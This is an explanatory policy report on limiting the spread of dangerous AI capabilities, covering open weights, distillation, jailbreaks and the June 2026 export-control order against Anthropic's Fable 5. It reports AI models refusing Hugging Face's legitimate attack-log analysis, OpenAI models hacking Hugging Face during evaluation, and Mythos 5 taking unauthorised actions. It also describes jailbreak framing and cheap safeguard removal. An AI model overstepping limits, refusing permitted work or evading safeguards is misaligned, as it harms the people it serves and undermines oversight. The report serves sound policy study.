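# Nonproliferation of dangerous AI capabilities: the options for limiting their spread when safety measures fail

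## How dangerous AI capabilities spread and what can be done about it

A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that would let a user, or the model itself, cause severe harm. The two most debated examples are finding and exploiting flaws in software, and helping a novice make a biological weapon. Proliferation is the spread of such a capability to more people, by any route. In AI policy, nonproliferation means any policy meant to prevent or delay that spread. Both terms come from arms control, as do some of the policies, but a model is a computer file that costs almost nothing to copy, and ordinary programmers and scientists use the same models that worry security officials.

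Frontier companies, those with the most capable models at a given time, usually sell access to a model and add safety measures against the worst uses. Nonproliferation becomes a pressing question when those measures fail, or when a government or the developer does not trust them. Frontier developers and the government institutes that assess AI risks now treat a major AI-assisted terrorist attack as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026.

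### Why the useful and the dangerous come together

Most dangerous capabilities are dual-use, meaning that the same skill can serve good and bad ends. For example, the ability to find software flaws helps attackers break in, but it also helps the software's owners fix the flaws. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a competition for AI systems that find such flaws. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), one system found, on its own, 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. The competition was meant to aid defence, but the same system would also be useful to criminals.

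The overlap also means that a safety measure can hinder the people it should protect. After an intrusion in July 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face wanted help analysing the attack logs. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus models refused, so Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM 5.2, James (2026) reports in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

In biology the clearest case is laboratory troubleshooting. Written protocols leave out much of the practical knowledge that makes an experiment work, and people usually acquire it at the bench. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, according to Bengio and colleagues. A vaccine researcher whose virus will not grow needs that help, and so does someone growing a virus as a weapon. (Whether the help would get a novice all the way to a weapon is a separate matter, since equipment, materials and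 manual skill still stand in the way.)

Almost any measure that reduces misuse also reduces legitimate use. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) calls this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff.

### Weights, access and safeguards

A model's weights are the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and serves the model to users over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. People often call such models "open source", though most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code. Some users of closed models get only a chat window, others can connect their own software to the model, and some can train it further on the developer's machines. Structured access means letting people use a model through a controlled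 service without giving them its weights.

A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure that stops a model from being used for harm. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, run separate filters on the models' inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious accounts and close them, and sometimes remove hazardous material from the training data. Many tie their strictest measures to a capability threshold, which is a preset level of dangerous capability that triggers a stated response. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added protections to new models under such schemes. Anthropic and OpenAI did so without firm proof that their models were dangerous, because they could not rule out the danger through testing.

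A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A late-2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. Far less effort can be enough. In a pilot described in *Guardrails Under Test*, the counterterrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism put requests for help with terrorism to 27 models, one question at a time and with no retries. When the stated purpose changed from causing harm to doing research but the technical content stayed the same, the share of requests the models fulfilled rose from 17 to 42 percent. About a third of all responses gave real assistance beyond what an ordinary web search would return, which specialists call uplift. The pilot was small, and 23 of the 27 models were open-weight, so the averages are weak evidence about any one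 closed service.

### Five routes of spread

A capability spreads most completely when its developer publishes the model's weights. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts a model can monitor and rate-limit usage, investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards, and shut the model down. It can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded. A hosting site can delete the file, which stops casual users, but anyone who saved it can post it again.

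Running a very large model still takes money and expertise, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the danger from the largest open models as concentrated among well-resourced actors. *Guardrails Under Test* argues that this offers little protection. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, on July 27, 2026. No individual could run it at home, but a single operator in a permissive country could remove its safeguards and rent it to anyone with an account. This second argument seems stronger, because only one such operator has to exist. British and American government testers had found that the version of Kimi K3 Moonshot served completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated cyberattack, compared with 28.5 for the best American systems.

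Stealing a model's weights has much the same effect as releasing them openly, but without the developer's consent. A thief would also get the strongest models, since closed models are on average more capable than open ones, and would have no reputation or licence to protect. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Developers can make some security improvements quickly, but securing buildings and hardware supply chains would probably take years.

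In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor can do it too, with only accounts on the stronger model's service. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from American models since at least late 2024, the trade outlet MeriTalk reported. The copy lacks the original's safeguards, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* stresses, though Anthropic also has a commercial reason to object to distillation by competitors. The copy is also usually weaker than the original. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said in April that foreign copiers cannot reproduce the full capabilities of the American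 models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

Capabilities also spread through independent replication, in which another developer reaches the same capability through its own research and training. Secrecy does not prevent this, though a shortage of chips might slow it. The usual evidence on its speed is the lag between the best closed models and the best open ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate of six months to a year from the research institute Epoch AI, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag at only several months. Because the lag reflects both replication and distillation, it does not measure how fast rivals would catch up if distillation stopped. It is also an average over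 general abilities, and a particular dangerous skill can arrive sooner or later than the average. When OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

A capability can also reach a new user without the weights moving, if the safeguards fail on a model the developer hosts. In November 2025 one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. Developers are better able to respond to this route than to the other four because they can see the traffic and close the account, but the attacker may then move to an open model that nobody monitors.

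A capability can also spread by one route and then another. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot publish model weights, so a capability they distilled from a closed American model could become available for anyone to download for free.

### What it means for safety measures to fail

"Failure" covers four situations, and they call for different responses.

A user may bypass a safeguard that mostly works. In the Tech Against Terrorism pilot, 15 percent of the responses opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the content anyway. A developer that hosts its own model can fix such a flaw, but should expect others to appear.

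A safeguard may also not be ready when the model is. This is mainly a problem for open-weight models, where filters and account checks no longer apply and protection has to be built into the model itself. Removing hazardous material from the training data looks like the most promising method. Bengio and colleagues report that it can resist later tampering ten times more effectively than defences added after training. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that researchers do not yet know which capabilities it works for. A developer without a ready safeguard can delay the release. OpenAI postponed its open-weight release in the summer of 2025, citing safety concerns.

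Once a model's weights are public, anyone with modest skill may be able to remove its safeguards. Removing a model's capacity to refuse is called "abliteration", and it is cheap. *Guardrails Under Test* describes a case in which removing the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model took one graphics card and less than $200, and cut its refusal rate to roughly one percent. In the pilot, two models with their safeguards removed complied with 89 and 100 percent of the harmful requests. Abliteration can damage a model's performance and gets harder as models grow, but it has worked on Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters.

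Finally, another developer may never add the safeguard. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction and released it with extra protections. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* points out that DeepSeek's open-weight R1 outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks that July and came with minimal constraints. General benchmarks do not measure weapons knowledge, so the comparison does not prove that R1 was equally dangerous, but it does show that one company's precautions do little to limit what another releases. The lack of safeguards is clearer among specialised biological models. A survey of 375 found safeguards of any kind in only 3 percent.

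A careful developer can fix a bypassed safeguard and hold a model back until its safeguards are ready, but it can do nothing about model weights that are already circulating or a rival that doesn't share its concerns. Much of the argument for state action and for preparing society starts from these two problems.

### The options

| Option | What it acts on | Who can impose it | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
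| Not building the capability | Whether the capability exists | The developer; governments, by law or treaty | Yes: training can start later |
| Limiting access | Who can use the model, and in what way | The developer; a government can require it | Yes, as long as the weights stay private |
| State controls | Chips, cloud computing, exports, publication of weights | Governments, alone or together | Yes, by changing the rule |
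| Stronger safeguards | What the model will do for a user | The developer; a government can require them | Yes on a served model; no one can update every copy of published weights |
| Resilience | The harm, whoever has the capability | Governments, companies, laboratories, hospitals | Yes, but there is rarely a reason to |

Resilience is society's capacity to prevent, withstand and recover from attacks. In biology, it includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling vaccines. In computing, it includes fixing flaws early and keeping backups offline. Resilience is the only option in the table that still works after every route of spread has opened. Because it takes time to build, some of its supporters accept restrictions as a way to gain that time. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer".

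In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell arrange measures against misuse by stage, from getting a capability, to using it for harm, to the response afterwards. They recommend acting at a later stage where that is enough, because early measures block more legitimate use. They would restrict the capability itself when the possible harm is severe, when later measures do too little, or when the restriction can be narrow. For example, a government that screens synthetic DNA has less need to control models' capabilities in virology.

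The last column of the table matters most when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is. A developer that keeps its weights private can still publish them later, but it cannot take them back once they are published. In a staged release, the developer therefore opens the model to growing groups of users and watches for surprises before deciding whether to publish the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends studying this approach further. Governments can also change course on closed models after release, as in June 2026, when an order took two Anthropic models offline.

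### Misuse and loss of control

The options above mainly address misuse, which Anderljung and Hazell define as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". Loss of control is a different danger, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely severe loss of control is, and some consider it implausible.

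An incident short of a full loss of control has already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating them, according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). No criminal had bought access to the models or removed a safeguard.

Not building a capability guards against both misuse and loss of control. So do state controls on chips, if they reduce the number of developers able to train models with that capability. In cybersecurity, resilience also helps with both, since neither a person nor a runaway model can exploit a flaw that has been repaired. Among safeguards, training a model to refuse dangerous requests is aimed at users, while monitoring the model's actions and confining it to a sealed-off computer environment also restrain the model itself. Limiting access helps least against loss of control. It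 reduces the number of places where a model runs and the number of people who might direct it badly, but the developer still has to run the model to test it, and the Hugging Face intrusion began in a test.

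## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5 to the public. Three days later the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down for everyone. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Within three months, the company and the government had tried limited access, safeguards and state controls on essentially the same capability.

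### Two versions of one model

In April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected defenders of important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic hoped to offer the same level of capability to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough. By June it judged that they were, and it released two versions of a single new model. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with the cyber safeguards lifted. Fable 5 went to the public with filters that send certain requests, including those about cybersecurity, to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

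In its launch post, Anthropic warned that without safeguards Fable's abilities "could be misused to cause serious damage". The company had paid outsiders to attack the filters, and in more than 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a range of harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule such jailbreaks out, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch them in time.

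The release also came a week after President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The order set up a channel for developers to show the government new models before release, and Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* stresses that participation is expressly voluntary. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials later complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order, while Anthropic maintained that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release.

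### From the jailbreak report to the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak within days of the launch. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The next day, officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat.

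Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. He required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened civil and criminal penalties and gave no reasons. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both for all customers and left only its older models online.

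Anthropic and the administration were in dispute before the jailbreak. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, Herrera and Nolan report, citing the Washington Post. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic removed the firm, according to a source close to Anthropic, but officials had already threatened export controls over the additions. The National Security Agency was also pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out. The jailbreak probably triggered the order without being its only cause.

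### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of sensitive civilian technology. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he cited a section of the act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation meant to keep American technology from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

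The order took the form of an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public comment. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

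The letter to Anthropic was much broader, applying to every foreign person regardless of country or purpose, although the regulation on military intelligence covers only a short list of countries. It was also the first time Commerce had treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

Commerce also had to assume that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it, and this is the most doubtful part of its case. A customer who sends Fable a question receives an answer, but not the weights or the code. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that remote access to cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. The "deemed export" rule treats giving controlled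 technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. This rule does not remove the difficulty, because it applies only if the technology has been released to the person.

Commerce could reply that access amounts to release because it makes distillation possible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule leaves out compiled programs, even though engineers can, with effort, recover the source code from them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) raises the possibility that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology, for example if they would help someone carry out a cyberattack. That could support a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not block such answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

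Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible, but Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". The courts never settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

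### Was the order justified?

The government had a serious argument. Anthropic had called Mythos too dangerous for general release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus's remark that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. Fable differed from Mythos only in its safeguards, which an outside company bypassed within days. By the government's account, Anthropic would neither fix the problem nor withdraw the model. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". A shutdown was also reversible, unlike a successful attack on a bank or a power grid.

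Anthropic disputed most of this. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had ever refused to fix anything. The company described the bypass as narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night. It said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that recalling models on such grounds would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

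Anthropic published more detail on June 30 in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had found the same flaws as Fable. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these tests are right, the jailbreak's marginal risk, the harm it added beyond what people could already do with other tools, was close to zero.

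The tests are Anthropic's own, and the company had a lot of money at stake, but others who knew the field tended to agree with it. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response was out of line with the report's contents. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the White House to lift the restrictions. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

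Officials gave a much graver account. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. The administration has published nothing to support this, so the public evidence favours Anthropic's account of how serious the jailbreak was. But officials may not have been able to know this on June 12. They had heard from six companies within a day, and a jailbreak that has so far produced only harmless results might still produce worse ones.

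Anthropic's warning about halting all releases holds only if any jailbreak is enough to justify an order. One official described a narrower rule to Axios, under which only models at the level of Mythos or above count as a threat to national security. At the time, that rule would have applied only to Anthropic. Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter, so other developers could not tell which rule he had applied.

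Some observers suspected that the government issued the order because of a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. A White House official told Axios that the two disputes were completely unrelated.

Both sides accepted government power over releases. Anthropic wrote on June 12 that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in an essay for such a power, tied to third-party assessments and protected against political favouritism.

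### The terms of the return

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). So the government first restored the version with fewer safeguards to users it trusted, while the public version stayed offline.

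Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, in exchange for three commitments. Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that he set no criteria for doing so and provided for no notice, hearing or appeal. (The firm had represented Legion LegalTech in its lawsuit.)

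In its own announcement, Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help them. It had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with the classifier in place. Many of Mythos's users waited longer because Anthropic was still negotiating access for the wider group of Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

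### Acting without a set procedure

The is-informed letter took the government from a phone call to a worldwide shutdown in a little over a day, which no process with hearings and public comment could match. That speed might have mattered a lot if the jailbreak had really given anyone the full abilities of Mythos. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee in July that these letters, unlike licences, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. S&P Global (2026) reports that this one went through no interagency review. Kessler insisted that it rested on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, and when asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

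But the government used export law, which was made for another purpose and sorts people by nationality, a poor guide to who might misuse a model. Under its literal terms, the letter left an American criminal free to use Fable but shut out a British hospital's security team and some of the Anthropic researchers best placed to repair the safeguards. The criminal lost access only because Anthropic could not tell its customers apart by nationality. The order also took Mythos away from the defenders who had been using it to find and fix flaws. A law written for dangerous models could have allowed a narrower order, such as one to block one kind of request while testers checked the jailbreak.

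No one outside the government knew what would end the ban, either. On June 18 two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether the department had tested other models against the same standard, what criteria it would use to restore access, and who would decide. Ordinary rules would have settled most of these questions in advance. Without such rules, the government and Anthropic bargained, and the officials who spoke to reporters complained as much about Anthropic's attitude as about its filters. One source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the solution might simply be an "attitude fix".

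The order also made cooperation with the government less voluntary for other developers. On June 26 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward, he answered that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A person familiar with the events had already described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime", though it lacked the published criteria that normally come with a licence.

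Two attempts to set criteria followed. Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Going by Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, that jailbreak would score very low on the first measure. The scale would not bind the government. The administration reportedly finished its own framework for reviewing new models in early August but, according to the Center for American Progress, declined to publish it.

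## The case for not building the capability

When the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had already built the capability that worried officials. Mythos Preview had existed since at least April, and its weights were stored on servers that someone might break into. The government and the company could only argue about who should use the capability, and with which filters. People who want to restrict development would decide whether to build a capability earlier, before a developer trains the model or partway through training.

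Proponents argue that no one can steal, leak or jailbreak a capability that does not exist, while later controls always leave some of these risks. A developer that limits access still holds weights that a thief could take. One that relies on safeguards has to expect jailbreaks, and anyone who gets the weights can train the refusals away. Restricting who can use a model does not help when the model itself causes the harm, as in the Hugging Face intrusion.

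Not building a capability offers protection only while every developer able to build it holds off. For some capabilities, it is already too late. Several companies' models can find and exploit software flaws, so in cybersecurity the argument now concerns models stronger than today's. Supporters of not building also disagree about whether the developer, a regulator or the legislature should decide.

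### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky set out the developer's version in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. He had worked on the idea the year before with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay deployment or development if those protections are not ready. Karnofsky calls the triggering capability a tripwire.

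His example is a model that could coach someone through making a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only if a determined attacker would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot yet meet these conditions "should not deploy or even store" such a model.

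The word "store" makes this a rule about development. An ordinary release rule lets a company keep an unsafe model on its own servers and use it internally. Karnofsky treats the file itself as the hazard, so a developer without adequate security would have to delete the model or stop before making it. He expects this to mean "pausing further AI development once there are warning signs" in practice. Under OpenAI's policy at the time, the company would similarly stop developing any model that still rated "critical" after safeguards.

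Evaluators looking for the warning signs cannot run the ideal test, which would be to give novices a model and see whether they could make a weapon. They can approximate it with laboratory tasks that use a harmless stand-in for the pathogen. They can also have a human expert play the model over chat to learn where novices most need help. The easiest tests to run, and the most common when Karnofsky wrote, are questions about biology and chemistry. Answering questions is easier than coaching a novice through months of work, so a model that fails is probably safe, but passing does not show that a model is dangerous. Karnofsky therefore recommends that developers leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest that the tripwire is near, without waiting for proof that the model has crossed it.

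People who expect the capability soon and people who think it will never arrive can accept the same commitment, because it requires protections when the capability arrives and costs little more than testing if it never does. The commitment also gives a company's security staff a deadline.

The weakness of a voluntary commitment is that the company writes the promise, runs the tests and interprets the results. Karnofsky did not expect such commitments to stop companies from "racing toward large commercial opportunities", and he wanted regulation to take over once the methods had matured. He also accepted escape clauses freeing a developer from its commitment if a less careful rival was close to building more capable models. The pressure he worried about seems real. The Next Web reports that Anthropic, whose policy was among those he cited, weakened its safety pledge in the first half of 2026.

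### Licences to develop

A development licence would take the decision away from the company, which would need a regulator's permission before it trained a model. The idea goes back at least to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which discussed licensing the deployment "and potentially the development" of frontier AI. The paper's 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

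"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" gives three reasons for regulating frontier models: dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and models can proliferate quickly. A licence that covers only release deals mainly with misuse by customers. It comes after any unexpected capability has appeared, and it does not stop a thief from taking the weights of an unreleased model.

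Nobody can test a model before it exists, so Anderljung and colleagues wanted their rules to cover models that *could* have dangerous capabilities. Regulators might at first identify these models by the computing power used to train them. The researchers also suggested risk assessments before training and a standard against large jumps in capability between generations, because when jumps are small, tests on today's model give a better idea of what the next one will do. They were tentative about these proposals and worried about both overregulation and regulators who could not keep up.

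Three years later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for something similar in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30. He wants the government to be able to block internal training as well as commercial releases, under a well-defined administrative process. Training would be legal unless the regulator vetoed it, whereas a licensing law makes training illegal until the regulator approves it. A slow or understaffed regulator would therefore let dangerous models through under a veto, but hold up safe ones under licensing. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he sees "many huge problems" with such a power but prefers it to trusting companies to judge their own risks.

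### Legal limits on named capabilities

A legislature could also forbid or restrict a specific capability for everyone. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) raises this possibility. Its executive summary proposes specific boundaries for only one capability, autonomous AI research and development, in which AI systems drive successive rounds of building more capable systems without meaningful human oversight. Specialists call this recursive self-improvement. AI-assisted research directed by people would stay legal, and the limits would tighten as the systems became more autonomous, capable and risky.

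Microsoft is more cautious about banning other capabilities. It wants legislatures to give governments powers in advance, in case a capability becomes too consequential to leave to private companies. Governments would first demand information, testing and safeguards, and could then restrict computing power or impose "stronger public control". Microsoft calls for an "evidence-based conversation" about putting the most dangerous capabilities off-limits altogether. It has not proposed a ban on models that can help with bioweapons or cyberattacks, and its summary addresses these risks mainly through mandatory government testing, customer identity checks and better defences.

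Autonomous research is in one respect easier to regulate than knowledge of viruses contained in a model, because companies carry it out and an inspector can ask them which models are running their experiments. But the law would have to draw a line on a continuum. Amodei, quoted by Lifland, points out that companies have for years used AI to write data-filtering code and to make calculations on their chips more efficient. He suggests a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.

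### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had held back its own next model, and wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that earlier in the year the company had paused work on unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

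Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, or how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei said the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

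According to the essay, Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, and it had limited its staff's use of one frontier model while testing continued. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that, as an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for capabilities research. Of all these measures, only the training delay postpones building a model. The release pause limits access to models that already exist, and the 14-day wait slows the work that leads to the next one.

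The training delay may do very little to postpone dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project used its model of how AI speeds up AI research to estimate what would happen if Anthropic held back one pretraining run for six weeks while continuing its research and development. Its median estimate was that dangerous capabilities would arrive 2 to 3 days later, which Lifland considers slightly too low.

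The gap between six weeks and three days is probably due mostly to the assumption that research continues during the delay. Researchers can keep finding better training methods and use them all when pretraining starts, so the model improves faster in training once it begins. They can also keep improving existing models through post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into a useful assistant or agent. According to Rojas, Amodei himself expects smaller-scale research to make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay.

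A wait that applies to every new model has a larger effect, because each model helps to build the next and the delays add up. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to make their own estimates of the delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI). They explain that even these delays are modest because researchers can keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

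| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
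| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

These numbers all come from a single model of a process that has never happened, and Lifland stresses how uncertain the estimates for the longer wait are. The numbers also describe AI progress in general, and a particular capability, such as helping with bioweapons, might arrive on a different schedule.

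Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a delay can set Anthropic back substantially against its competitors and have only a tiny effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic's weights are much harder to steal in January than they were in November, which the AI Futures estimate does not measure. However, a short pause by one company looks like a weak way to prevent a capability from existing.

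### If rivals carry on

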